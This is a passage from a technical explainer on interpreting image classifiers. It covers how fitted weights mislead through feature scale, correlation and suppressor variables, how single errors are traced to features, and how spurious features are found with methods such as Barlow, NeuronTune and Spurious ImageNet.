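All of these scores except mutual information start from fitted weights, which can mislead in several ways. The simplest is that a weight's size depends on the scale of its feature's activations. Multiplying a feature's activations by 10 and dividing its weights by 10 leaves every prediction the same. In the hummingbird example, this would cut the rare feature's weight from 3.0 to 0.3 and move it from first place to last in the ranking by weight. The mean and standard deviation of its contribution would not change.

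scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for a widely used software library, shows the effect in a model of wages fitted to a 1985 survey of 534 people. The weight for union membership is nearly four times as large as the weight for age. But membership is either 0 or 1, while age varies over decades. After multiplication by each feature's standard deviation, age, experience and education turn out to influence the model most.

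Standardizing the features before fitting, as Wong and colleagues did for their sparse layers, removes this problem. Activations also need to be standardized before they are combined. When Moayeri and colleagues ranked images by how strongly they showed a class's spurious features, they first standardized each feature within the class so that features with large activations would not dominate the average.

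### Correlated features

Suppose one feature responds to a feeder's glass bottle and another to its red base, and the two always have the same activation. The logit then depends only on the sum of their weights. Weights of 0.9 and 0, 0.45 and 0.45, or 3.9 and −3.0 all produce the same predictions, but a reader would draw quite different conclusions from each pair about what the network has learned.

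The elastic net's squared penalty favours weights of 0.45 and 0.45, so each feature looks half as important as the feeder really is, while its absolute-value penalty may keep either feature. With no penalty, strongly but imperfectly correlated features can get large weights of opposite sign.

When scikit-learn refitted the wage model on 25 different subsets of the data with almost no regularization penalty, the weights for age and experience always had opposite signs, but which one was positive varied. Removing age from the model made the weight for experience vary much less. Refitting on different subsets is therefore a useful check before basing an explanation on a single weight.

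Even a stable weight can have an unexpected sign, because it describes the effect of changing one feature while all the others stay fixed. The first version of the wage model had a negative weight for age, although older people in the survey tended to earn more. Similarly, a feature that tracks gender might have a negative weight even when women get higher scores overall, if other features that track gender have positive weights.

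Mean contributions don't solve this problem. With weights of 3.9 and −3.0, the bottle feature would have a mean contribution of 2.34, almost as high as the beak's, and the base feature would have −1.80. Neural PCA does better here. Because the two contributions always move together, they form a single component, and its effect on the logit depends only on the sum of the weights:

$$\alpha(x) = (w_1 + w_2)\,\big(\phi(x) - \bar{\phi}\big)$$

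The standard deviation of this component is 1.29 for all three pairs of weights. Real features are imperfectly correlated, so their grouping is less clear.

### Suppressor features

A feature can also have a large weight when it has no connection with the class. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why, using brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal $s$ mixed with a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance:

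$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The best weights are 1 and −1. They are equal in size, but the second sensor carries no information about the signal, and the model uses it only to subtract the disturbance. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

The same thing could happen in an image classifier if a beak feature also rose with the photograph's brightness. For example, a beak might add 1 to the beak feature, while bright light adds 2 to both features.

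| Photograph | Beak feature | Brightness feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird, dim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hummingbird, bright | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| No bird, dim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No bird, bright | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The beak feature alone would rank the bright photograph without a bird above the dim photograph of a hummingbird. Subtracting the brightness feature separates the two classes perfectly, even though half the photographs in each class are bright.

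A suppressor's weight can be positive, and it can be larger than the weight of the informative feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the best classifier gives the suppressor twice the weight of the informative feature. The informative feature alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the suppressor 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the general rule for two features with normally distributed noise:

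$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

Here $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of that noise. The suppressor's weight depends entirely on the noise. In Haufe and colleagues' example, $c$ is about −0.77 and $s_1$ is about 2.6 times $s_2$, which gives the ratio of 2.

Suppressors could easily lead to a false finding of bias. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need a weight for age to judge whether a reading is unusually high. Someone reading the weights might conclude that the model treats older people unfairly, when the weight corrects for a difference between age groups. The paper also lists lighting and weather as possible suppressors in image classification.

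Ablation doesn't reliably distinguish suppressors from informative features. Wilming and colleagues showed that removing a suppressor, or shuffling its values between examples, makes predictions worse, just as removing an informative feature does. They count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the class, so they treat this result as a false positive. For someone who wants to know what the network uses, the result is correct, because the network does use the suppressor. But it would be a mistake to call the suppressor a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) makes this point about watermarks in images, which a model may use only to cancel their effect on other features.

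Haufe and colleagues propose looking at how each feature varies with the model's output instead of at its weight:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_j(x),\, f_k(x)\big)$$

Over the four photographs in the table, this covariance is 0.25 for the beak feature and 0 for brightness. In simulations with 64 sensors, where the true pattern of the signal was known, the fitted weights correlated with that pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the covariance-based estimates.

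Sparse fitting did not solve the problem in these simulations. Weights fitted with a penalty on absolute values had a correlation of 0.65 with the true pattern and were still large at sensors that picked up only the disturbance. A sparse decision layer may therefore keep suppressors among its few features. Removing correlations between features before fitting is not enough either. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tested several ways of doing this on a two-feature example, and only one, partial regression, removed the suppressor's influence.

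Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, found the same problem inside image networks. They looked for the direction in a layer's activations that represents a concept, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph of a skin lesion. The usual method fits a linear classifier to images with and without the concept and takes its weights as the direction. On three datasets where the true direction was known, covariance matched it more closely than the classifier's weights did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16. The weights were better at separating the two sets of images, which they were fitted to do.

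Covariance also has a weakness, because it can be high for a feature that the decision layer doesn't use. If feeders usually appear alongside beaks, a feeder feature with a weight of zero will still vary with the "hummingbird" logit. It therefore helps to check both numbers. A weight near zero despite a large covariance suggests that the feature only accompanies the ones the layer uses. Checking both can also reveal a possible suppressor, which has a large weight but a covariance near zero.

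## Tracing wrong predictions to features

The scores in the previous section rank features for a whole class. Explaining a single wrong prediction takes a different calculation, one that shows which features put the wrong class ahead of the right one on that input. The gap between the two classes' logits splits exactly into one part per feature, but it is harder to decide which parts to call the cause.

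### Splitting the margin of one error

Call this gap the margin. For a predicted class $p$ and a true class $t$, feature $j$'s part of it is the term from the earlier formula:

$$m_j(x) = (w_{pj} - w_{tj})\,\phi_j(x)$$

A positive $m_j$ favours the wrong answer and a negative one favours the right answer.

The table splits the margin for another invented photograph of a bee on a bird feeder, again without constants.

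| Feature | Activation | Weight for "hummingbird" | Weight for "bee" | Contribution to "hummingbird" | Contribution to "bee" | Part of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.2 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.24 | −0.06 | +0.3 |
| Feeder | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.60 | 0.40 | +3.2 |
| Stripes | 2.0 | −0.4 | 1.3 | −0.80 | 2.60 | −3.4 |
| **Total** | | | | **3.04** | **2.94** | **+0.1** |

The network scores "hummingbird" 0.1 points above the true class, "bee". The feeder feature contributes 3.2 of the 3.5 points in favour of "hummingbird", and zeroing it puts "bee" ahead by 3.1. But zeroing the beak feature, which is barely active, also corrects the mistake, putting "bee" ahead by 0.2. The true class overtakes the predicted one whenever the zeroed feature contributed more than the margin between them. When the margin is narrow, many minor features meet that condition, so a changed prediction alone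 does not identify the cause.

The sizes of the parts and the effect of a small change in the photograph are more informative. If a leaf hid some of the bee's stripes and lowered their activation to 1.5, "hummingbird" would lead by 0.95. Zeroing the feeder would still correct the error, but zeroing the beak would not. The feeder can therefore explain many similar mistakes, while the beak matters only when the two classes are almost tied.

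Weak evidence for the right answer can also cause a wrong prediction. If the stripes had an activation of 2.1 instead of 2.0, the network would have answered "bee". Zeroing can't reveal this because it only removes evidence. The investigator has to raise the activation, or compare the photograph with similar ones that the network classified correctly.

*VisionLogic* (2025) describes a way to find a small set of features that is enough to produce an answer. The method sorts the features by their contribution to the predicted class, then adds their contributions to all the logits, one feature at a time, until the predicted class has the highest logit. In the bee example, it would stop after the feeder, which alone gives "hummingbird" 3.6 points and "bee" 0.4. But the method sets every other feature to zero, including those that count against the answer. Restoring the stripes while leaving the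 beak at zero puts "bee" ahead, 3.0 to 2.8.

### Evidence that two classes share

Some features raise both logits and mostly cancel out in the margin. This is common when the two classes look alike. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, studied it in a ResNet-50 that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. They described the network's activations on beagles as mixtures of ten patterns, or concepts, and measured how much each concept moved the margin between the two breeds. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$ in the activations and $u_i$ is the amount of it in an image, a linear decision layer gives it this part of the margin between classes $a$ and $b$:

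$$u_i\,(w_a - w_b)\cdot v_i$$

One concept that mattered a lot for "beagle" in general had much less effect on the choice between "beagle" and "foxhound". Another looked less important for "beagle" overall but strongly favoured "foxhound". A list of the features that matter most to "beagle" would therefore have been a misleading explanation of this confusion.

Several important concepts made large contributions to both "beagle" and "foxhound". More of the concepts clearly favoured "beagle" when it was compared with "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed the network confuses with beagles less often. Removing the two concepts that mattered most to the choice between beagle and foxhound also changed the network's preference for dogs over everything else, so these concepts probably represent much of what dogs have in common. In such a case, the confusion may arise because the network has few features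 that distinguish the two breeds, rather than because of any single feature.

Visser and colleagues tested their scores on 202 pairs of classes. Removing the two highest-scoring concepts moved the margin more than removing two random ones. Their scores outperformed a ranking by general importance most clearly for concepts that favoured the rival class. They advise caution about the exact size of the scores, because ten concepts only approximate the network's activations.

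Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in the weights of a sparse decision layer. The more features two classes shared, the more often the network confused them. For example, it confused "pier" and "suspension bridge" 16% of the time in one direction and 24% in the other. An investigator can look up such shared features before examining any individual mistake.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier in which these sums are exact even for features in earlier layers. The classifier computes its logits from the latents of an SAE, so there is no reconstruction error. Its other layers have no constants, and for any one image each layer's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. This design lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points.

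The worked example is a picture of basketball that the classifier labelled "volleyball". A heatmap of the important pixels didn't explain the mistake, but the latents were more useful. Four of them, for balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs, contributed to both logits, while one contributed only to "volleyball" and another only to "basketball". The shared latents explain why these two classes scored higher than the other 998. They can explain why volleyball beat basketball only to the extent that they added more to the volleyball logit than to the basketball logit.

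FaCT has two drawbacks for tracing errors. First, it explains only its own mistakes, so an investigator would have to replace an ordinary network with FaCT to use it. Second, the weights in its sums depend on the image, so removing one latent can change the contributions of the others. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted latents from a middle layer, accuracy collapsed after a few deletions because a small set of latents contributed to every decision. If zeroing one of these latents changes a wrong answer, that is weak evidence that the latent caused the error, because zeroing it would also change many right answers.

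### How often one feature can correct an error

Wong and colleagues could correct over 30% of the ImageNet errors of a network with a sparse decision layer by zeroing one feature per error. They repeated the count on an adversarially trained network. For each error, they calculated $m_j$ for every feature, zeroed only the feature with the highest value, and checked whether the prediction changed to the true class. It did for 26% of the errors, or 5,673 images.

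These counts cover errors that zeroing one feature could correct. As the beak example shows, zeroing a different feature might also have corrected some of them. The sparse layer also makes such corrections more likely, because a dense layer can spread the same evidence over many features, so that zeroing one leaves the others in place.

The researchers then tested whether people could see the patterns that had caused the network's errors. They drew 1,330 images at random from the 5,673 and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk without the true or predicted label. Each image appeared next to pictures of two features. One was the feature that most favoured the true class. The other was either the feature that most favoured the predicted class or, as a control, a feature chosen at random from all 2,048. The workers marked which patterns appeared in the image and which matched it better.

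| Second feature shown | Workers saw it in the image | Workers preferred it to the true class's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Top feature for the predicted class | 70.70% | 60.12% |
| Random feature | 16.63% | 10.58% |

In most of these images, then, the misleading feature had responded to something that people could also see. This can help with repairs. For example, the feature behind one wrong answer of "maraca" responded to red tips, and Wong and colleagues suggest adding training photographs of maracas without red tips. Workers usually preferred the wrong class's feature, which may also mean that some of the images contain both objects or are mislabeled, in which case the dataset is partly at fault.

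The 70.70% figure applies only to errors that zeroing one feature had corrected. The study excluded the other three quarters of the network's mistakes, and people might find their causes harder to see. The control was also easy to beat, because a random feature may not be active in the image.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) found much smaller effects in a network trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft in photographs. The network was 92.2% accurate. Its last stage divides each photograph into a grid of 49 positions and computes 768 activations for each position. An SAE turned these into 8,192 latents. Sharma chose eight that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each latent, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most, then either suppressed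 the latent or blurred the image. The table gives averages over the eight latents.

| Change | Fall in the true class's logit | Fall for a random control | Predictions changed | Predictions changed by the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the latent at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Suppress the latent at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
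| Blur the patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |

The latents identified parts of the image that the network needed, since blurring those parts did far more damage than blurring others. But ablating any single latent had little effect. The largest drop in the logit was only 0.237, from ablating a latent for the wings and engines of the Boeing 747. Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over many latents and positions, and suggests ablating related latents together. Blurring has a similar effect because it disturbs every latent that depends on the blurred region, but it can also produce images unlike any in the training data.

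The two results are compatible because the experiments differed. Sharma selected the patches that activated each latent most strongly, not errors, and the network probably classified most of those photographs correctly and by a wide margin. Suppressing a latent everywhere narrowed the correct class's lead by 0.113 on average, which changes the answer only if the lead was smaller than that. Wong and colleagues studied mistakes, where the true class may be only slightly behind, and used a decision layer that spreads the evidence over few features. Sharma also tested only eight hand-picked latents out of 8,192. Still, the aircraft results are a reason to report how far an ablation moves the margin as well as whether it changes the answer.

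### Finding what many errors have in common

An engineer who wants to improve a network needs to know which mistakes recur. Splitting the margin of every error would produce thousands of explanations, many about features that happened to tip a close decision. The engineer can instead collect all the errors for one class and look for a feature that distinguishes them from the correct predictions.

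Barlow, a method of this kind by Singla and colleagues, groups images by true or predicted label. For each group, it selects the 20 features with the highest mutual information with the errors and fits a decision tree to them. A decision tree splits the images by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a feature's activation is below some threshold. Barlow limits the tree to three questions in a row because the purpose is to give engineers a few rules they can read, not to predict every error.

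Two numbers describe each group of images $C$ that the tree produces. The error rate is the share of the group that the network misclassifies, and the error coverage is the share of all the errors that fall into the group:

$$ER(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{images in } C}, \qquad EC(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{errors in all images studied}}$$

A useful group has a high error rate and also covers a large share of the network's errors. A group of three images with three errors has an error rate of 100%, but it may cover almost none of the network's errors. A group that contains every image covers all the errors, but its error rate is the same as the overall rate, so it doesn't help explain them. Barlow therefore reports only groups that exceed the overall error rate by a set minimum and have large enough coverage. In their evaluation, Singla and colleagues required an increase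 of 10 percentage points and a coverage of 20%.

In their purse example, a standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.85% of the purse photographs in ImageNet's training set. The tree split the photographs by a feature that responds to buckles. Photographs with a low value for this feature had an error rate of 41.79% and accounted for 64.09% of all the errors. For a class of 1,300 photographs, this means that about 615 had a low value, and they accounted for about 257 of the 401 errors.

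| Photographs of purses | Number | Errors | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckle feature low | 615 | 257 | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| Buckle feature high | 685 | 144 | 21.0% | 35.9% |
| All | 1,300 | 401 | 30.9% | 100% |

The coverage of 64% overstates how many errors the missing buckle could explain. If the network had misclassified only 21% of the purses in the low group, as it did in the high group, it would have made about 129 errors there instead of 257. The missing buckle could therefore explain about 128 errors, roughly a third of the total.

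The usual measures of a classifier would make this tree look worthless. Most photographs in both groups are correctly classified, so a tree that predicts the more common outcome in each group never predicts an error. Singla and colleagues instead average the groups' error rates, weighted by coverage:

$$\mathrm{ALER} = \sum_l ER(C_l)\,EC(C_l)$$

For purses, this average leaf error rate is $0.418 \times 0.641 + 0.210 \times 0.359$, or about 0.343, which is 3.5 percentage points above the overall error rate. Because the leaf error rate is a weighted average, at least one group must have an error rate at least that high.

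The rules for other classes are just as short. All of these come from trees with a single question.

| Images studied | Rule | Overall error rate | Error rate in the group | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label "baseball" | Stitching feature low | 10.69% | 30.34% | 97.12% |
| True label "monastery" | Greenery feature low | 38.61% | 63.45% | 35.43% |
| True label "maillot" (a swimsuit) | Water feature high | 65.92% | 75.64% | 48.19% |
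| Predicted label "Rhodesian ridgeback" | Dog collar feature low | 20.93% | 31.84% | 45.61% |

When Barlow grouped images by true label, one question was enough to find a group that met both of the evaluation's requirements in 59.6% of ImageNet's classes, compared with 21.1% when it grouped them by predicted label. With up to three questions, the figures rose to 90.0% and 64.9%, respectively.

### Core features with too much weight

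Greenery and collars are spurious features because they are not part of the monastery or the dog. Buckles and stitching do belong to the object. Singla and colleagues call such a feature overemphasized if the network relies on it too heavily to recognise the object without it. A purse without a visible buckle still has a strap, a clasp and a recognisable shape, so a network that gave these enough weight could still recognise the purse.

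The repair depends on whether the feature is spurious or overemphasized. For a spurious feature, Singla and colleagues suggest collecting images that break the association, such as Rhodesian ridgebacks without collars. For an overemphasized one, they suggest hiding the feature in some training images so that the network has to learn other features. Removing the buckle feature from the decision layer would probably make the predictions worse, because a buckle is real evidence for a purse.

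Barlow can't distinguish the two kinds, so a person has to judge what each feature responds to. Singla and colleagues asked 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft to do this, each examining trees for two groups of images. All 14 could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could for both. The main difficulty was a feature that responded to two things at once, such as sky and wires. One participant noticed that a feature used to explain errors on seat belts seemed to detect hair. Participants most often proposed collecting more data to fix the errors, but the study didn't measure whether their remedies would have worked.

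The rules describe correlations. Purses without buckles might be harder to recognise for some other reason, for example because more of them are soft bags that resemble other classes. An investigator can't test the buckle rule by zeroing that feature in the network that made the mistakes, because Barlow's features come from a separate network. Like any method that begins with recorded mistakes, Barlow misses spurious features that have not yet caused any.

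*CB-SLICE* (2026) groups errors by named concepts instead of unnamed features. It works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts, such as "striped body", and then predict the class from them. Errors in these models usually begin with a wrongly predicted concept. The method groups images that have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts, so one group might contain bees whose stripes the model missed. These groups describe the failure more precisely than a high error rate does, but the method requires a concept bottleneck model and images with concept labels.

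### Comparing activations in right and wrong predictions

If a feature misleads a network about a class, it should be more active when the network gets that class wrong. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, turned this idea into a score for each feature $j$ and class $k$:

$$\delta_{jk} = \operatorname{median}_{\text{wrong}}(\phi_j) - \operatorname{median}_{\text{right}}(\phi_j)$$

Both medians are calculated over images whose true label is $k$. Suppose the feeder feature has a median activation of 3.0 on the bee images that a network misclassifies and 0.2 on those it classifies correctly. Its score for "bee" is 2.8, and NeuronTune marks it as biased because the score is above zero. The stripe feature would get a negative score because it has a higher median activation on the bee images that the network classifies correctly.

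NeuronTune then sets all the biased features to zero and retrains the decision layer on equal numbers of examples from each class. It doesn't need anyone to label the spurious patterns in advance. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately. Waterbirds and CelebA are image datasets, and CelebA contains celebrity faces that models classify by hair colour. For MultiNLI, models predict whether one sentence follows from another, and for CivilComments, whether an online comment is toxic.

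| Dataset | Original model | Retrained, no features zeroed | Retrained, biased features zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

The middle column shows how much of the gain came from retraining on balanced classes alone. On CelebA, zeroing the biased features added 29 percentage points. On CivilComments it added less than one point, so the improvement there is little evidence that the method found the features responsible. Average accuracy fell on all four datasets, for example from 97.3% to 94.4% on Waterbirds.

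The method has to remove the biased features completely. One variant reached 87.3% on CelebA when it multiplied the biased activations by zero, but only 71.5% when it multiplied them by 0.2. The retrained layer can presumably compensate for a weakened feature by giving it a larger weight.

When Zheng and colleagues looked for biased features in the training data instead of held-out data, accuracy on the worst group fell from 92.2% to 78.0% on Waterbirds and from 72.1% to 42.0% on MultiNLI. A network may have memorised its training examples, so its few errors on them can differ from those it makes on new data. This is also a concern for Barlow's results, which come from ImageNet's training set.

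NeuronTune would keep the buckle feature, because its activation is lower in the purses that the network misses, which makes its score negative. Barlow would report the feature, because mutual information has no sign. NeuronTune is therefore suited to finding features that push towards a wrong answer, but it doesn't detect excessive reliance on a core feature.

The median also hides features that are active in fewer than half of the errors. Suppose a feeder appears in 30% of the bee images that a network misclassifies, and the feature for the feeder is inactive in the rest. The median is then zero and the score can't be positive, even if the feeder caused all the errors in that 30%. A positive score also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Zheng and colleagues say that most features mix core and spurious patterns, and that "biased" means only that the feature tends to be active when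 the prediction is wrong.

NeuronTune also removes a feature for every class if it is biased for one. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is safe in a well-defined task, where a pattern that misleads the network about one class should not be essential to another. That may be true with two or three classes, but in a dataset with classes for both bees and bird feeders, the feature that misleads the network about bees would be the best evidence for a feeder.

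### Predicting errors from SAE latents

Researchers can use the same comparison to detect a possible mistake before they know the true label. Ma and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from SAE latents, whether the image model CLIP had misclassified an image. They averaged each latent over the whole image, kept the 300 most active of the 49,152, and passed these to the second network. They then trained the SAE and the second network together to make the latents more useful for recognising errors. The errors included ordinary mistakes and ones the researchers caused by adding noise or blur to the images or by deliberately attacking them.

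They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Dataset | SAE latents | Best competing method | CLIP's activations without an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.9% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 85.6% | 80.6% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 81.4% | 77.6% | 64.6% |

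The predictor is far from reliable on ImageNet. At the threshold that gave a true-positive rate of 95%, its false-positive rate was 64.6%.

Ma and colleagues also looked at which latents were active when CLIP failed. Of the 1,000 latents active most often during correct predictions, 703 respond mainly to a particular class. The number was only 586 for ordinary errors, 616 for errors on noisy or blurred images and 627 for errors caused by attacks. Latents for style, or for patterns common to many classes, replaced them. For example, when blurring or noise led CLIP to misclassify triumphal arches, a latent for the underside of an arch was no longer among the most active.

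This resembles the case of the bee with faint stripes, where the main problem is weak evidence for the right answer. Weak evidence would also explain why zeroing a single feature leaves so many errors uncorrected. But the counts compare different images, and some are harder to recognise. A missing latent could cause the error, or a blurred picture could cause both. The joint training also made the latents more specific to particular classes, so an ordinary SAE might show a smaller difference.

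Showing a causal effect requires changing the latents and checking whether CLIP's answers improve. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with one image, a truck that CLIP labelled "automobile". They set the latents associated with "automobile" to zero and rebuilt CLIP's activations from the rest, and CLIP then labelled the image "truck". If the predictor still predicts an error after such a change, the procedure repeats with more latents removed. They give no success rate for this procedure. Removing the evidence for "automobile" lowers that class's score whatever caused the mistake, so a convincing test would also count how often the procedure leads to a different wrong answer or makes a correct answer wrong.

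## Finding shortcuts that test accuracy does not show

Methods that start from recorded mistakes, such as Barlow and NeuronTune, can't find a shortcut that hasn't yet caused a mistake. A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so a shortcut that works on the training set tends to work on the test set too. Kirichenko and colleagues mention networks that recognised pneumonia from the metal tokens that particular hospitals leave in their chest X-rays. Test X-rays from the same hospitals would contain the same tokens, so accuracy would stay high until someone used the network at other hospitals.

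### Class extensions and shared features

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harmful spurious feature. Let $C_k$ be the set of images containing the object of class $k$, and $S$ the set of images containing the spurious feature.

In a spurious class extension, the network predicts $k$ for everything in $C_k \cup S$ instead of $C_k$ alone. In ImageNet's training set, for example, hummingbird feeders appear only in photographs labelled "hummingbird", so training does not penalize the network for treating a feeder as a hummingbird. The error appears only on images of feeders without hummingbirds, and a test set with the same pattern has none, so test accuracy does not reveal it.

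A spurious shared feature appears in two classes but is more common in one. Jets of water, for example, appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and the network mislabels many photographs of fountains with jets as "fireboat". In symbols, it predicts $k$ on $C_l \cap S$, where the right answer is $l$. These mistakes lower test accuracy only for "fountain", and the accuracy for "fireboat" can look excellent.

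A feature that detects hummingbird feeders can cause a model to label empty feeders "hummingbird". It can also cause the model to mislabel photographs of bees as "hummingbird", because these often contain flowers, and feeders have parts that imitate flowers.

### Adding noise to core and spurious regions

Singla and Feizi searched for shortcuts without using the network's mistakes. They studied 232 ImageNet classes, including those on which several networks were most and least accurate. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of a class's top five features responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 features across 93 classes were spurious, meaning they responded to a separate object or the background. All five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

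These features came from an adversarially trained network, and the judgements alone don't show how much an ordinary network depends on the same patterns. To measure that, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training images of the class that activated each feature most. They used the feature's heatmap as a mask $m$, with values from 0 to 1, and added random noise $z$ where the mask was high:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

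The constant $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The method uses noise instead of black patches because a patch unlike anything in the training data could lower accuracy by itself. In a second study, workers compared the images with the highest and lowest activations among the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the heatmaps covered the same thing in both.

In the most striking case, a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified 95.4% of images of drakes (male ducks). Mild noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while the same noise on any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The network was identifying drakes mostly by their surroundings. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature did.

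Two classes with the same test accuracy can differ greatly in how much they depend on spurious regions of the image. Without noise, accuracy was 100% for both "triumphal arch" and "ostrich". Strong noise on the spurious regions reduced it to about 40% for arches and almost zero for ostriches.

One weakness of the noise test is that a noisy photograph is still unusual. Moayeri and colleagues avoided this by using only natural images. They extended the search to all 1,000 classes, found 630 spurious features in 357 of them, and ranked each class's images by how strongly they showed its spurious features. They compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation images. All 89 models they tested were roughly 10 to 30 points less accurate when the spurious features were absent. The gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and models tended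 to have large gaps on the same classes (the average correlation was 0.69). This suggests that the training data matters more than the network's design.

In 15.7% of the classes, the models did worse when the spurious feature was present. Accuracy on "car wheel" was 54.2 points lower for images that prominently showed a car body, because a car body is a core feature of several car classes. Some of these errors reflect problems with the labels. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the high-ranked images contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% of the low-ranked ones.

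### Photographs of the feature without the object

A fall in accuracy when the water is noisy or missing shows that the network uses water, but water alone might not be enough to produce the answer "drake". Neuhaus and colleagues count a feature as harmful only if it can produce the answer on its own. They looked for such features with neural PCA, which groups neurons whose contributions vary together.

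A machine learning researcher checked the ten components chosen for each class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. For each component, the researcher saw a generated image that maximised it and the five training images in which it was highest. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if it showed something other than the class's object in all six images, with heatmaps mainly off the object. A second person checked the 337 marked components and rejected 15, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

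Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that showed the feature without the object. They sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by the value of the component. Among the highest-ranked, they found graffiti that four networks all labelled "freight car" and plants that all four labelled "koala". OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, so many of the photographs they found for "hummingbird" showed red flowers. They therefore added photographs of feeders from Flickr.

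They used this search to build a test set called Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 of the features. A photograph was included only if two people agreed that it showed the feature and not the object, and at least two of the four networks gave it the wrong label.

To score a network, they compare these photographs with ordinary test photographs of the class. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher probability for the class to a random photograph of the real object than to a random photograph of the spurious feature. Suppose a network gives three photographs of hummingbirds probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for "hummingbird", and gives two photographs of empty feeders 0.7 and 0.3. The hummingbird has the higher probability in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A network that ignored feeders should have an AUC of 1.

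The table gives the average AUC over the 100 classes. The last column is for SpuFix, a repair described below. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
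| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L CLIP | Two billion captioned images, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

Training on ImageNet-21k raised ConvNeXt-L's score from 0.803 to 0.910, although its accuracy on ImageNet rose by only 2.2 points. This is probably because bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes in ImageNet-21k, so the network has to tell them apart from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Part of the benefit disappears when the network goes back to ImageNet's 1,000 classes, since ConvNeXt-L scored 0.943 before that step.

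A network with a high AUC for a class can still make serious errors, because AUC depends on how the class's probability compares between images, not on which class the network predicts. If every hummingbird scored 0.99 and every empty feeder 0.90, the AUC would be 1, but the network would still call every feeder a hummingbird. A similar error occurred with "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for the class but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill". For "puck", its AUC was 0.69, and it gave that label to all the photographs of the spurious feature. The puck is tiny or invisible in many training images, so in practice the class represents ice hockey players and the edge of the rink.

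The test set contains only photographs that had already misled at least two of four particular networks, so the scores don't measure how often a network would misclassify photographs of feeders or flags in general.

### Why the two studies disagree about hummingbirds

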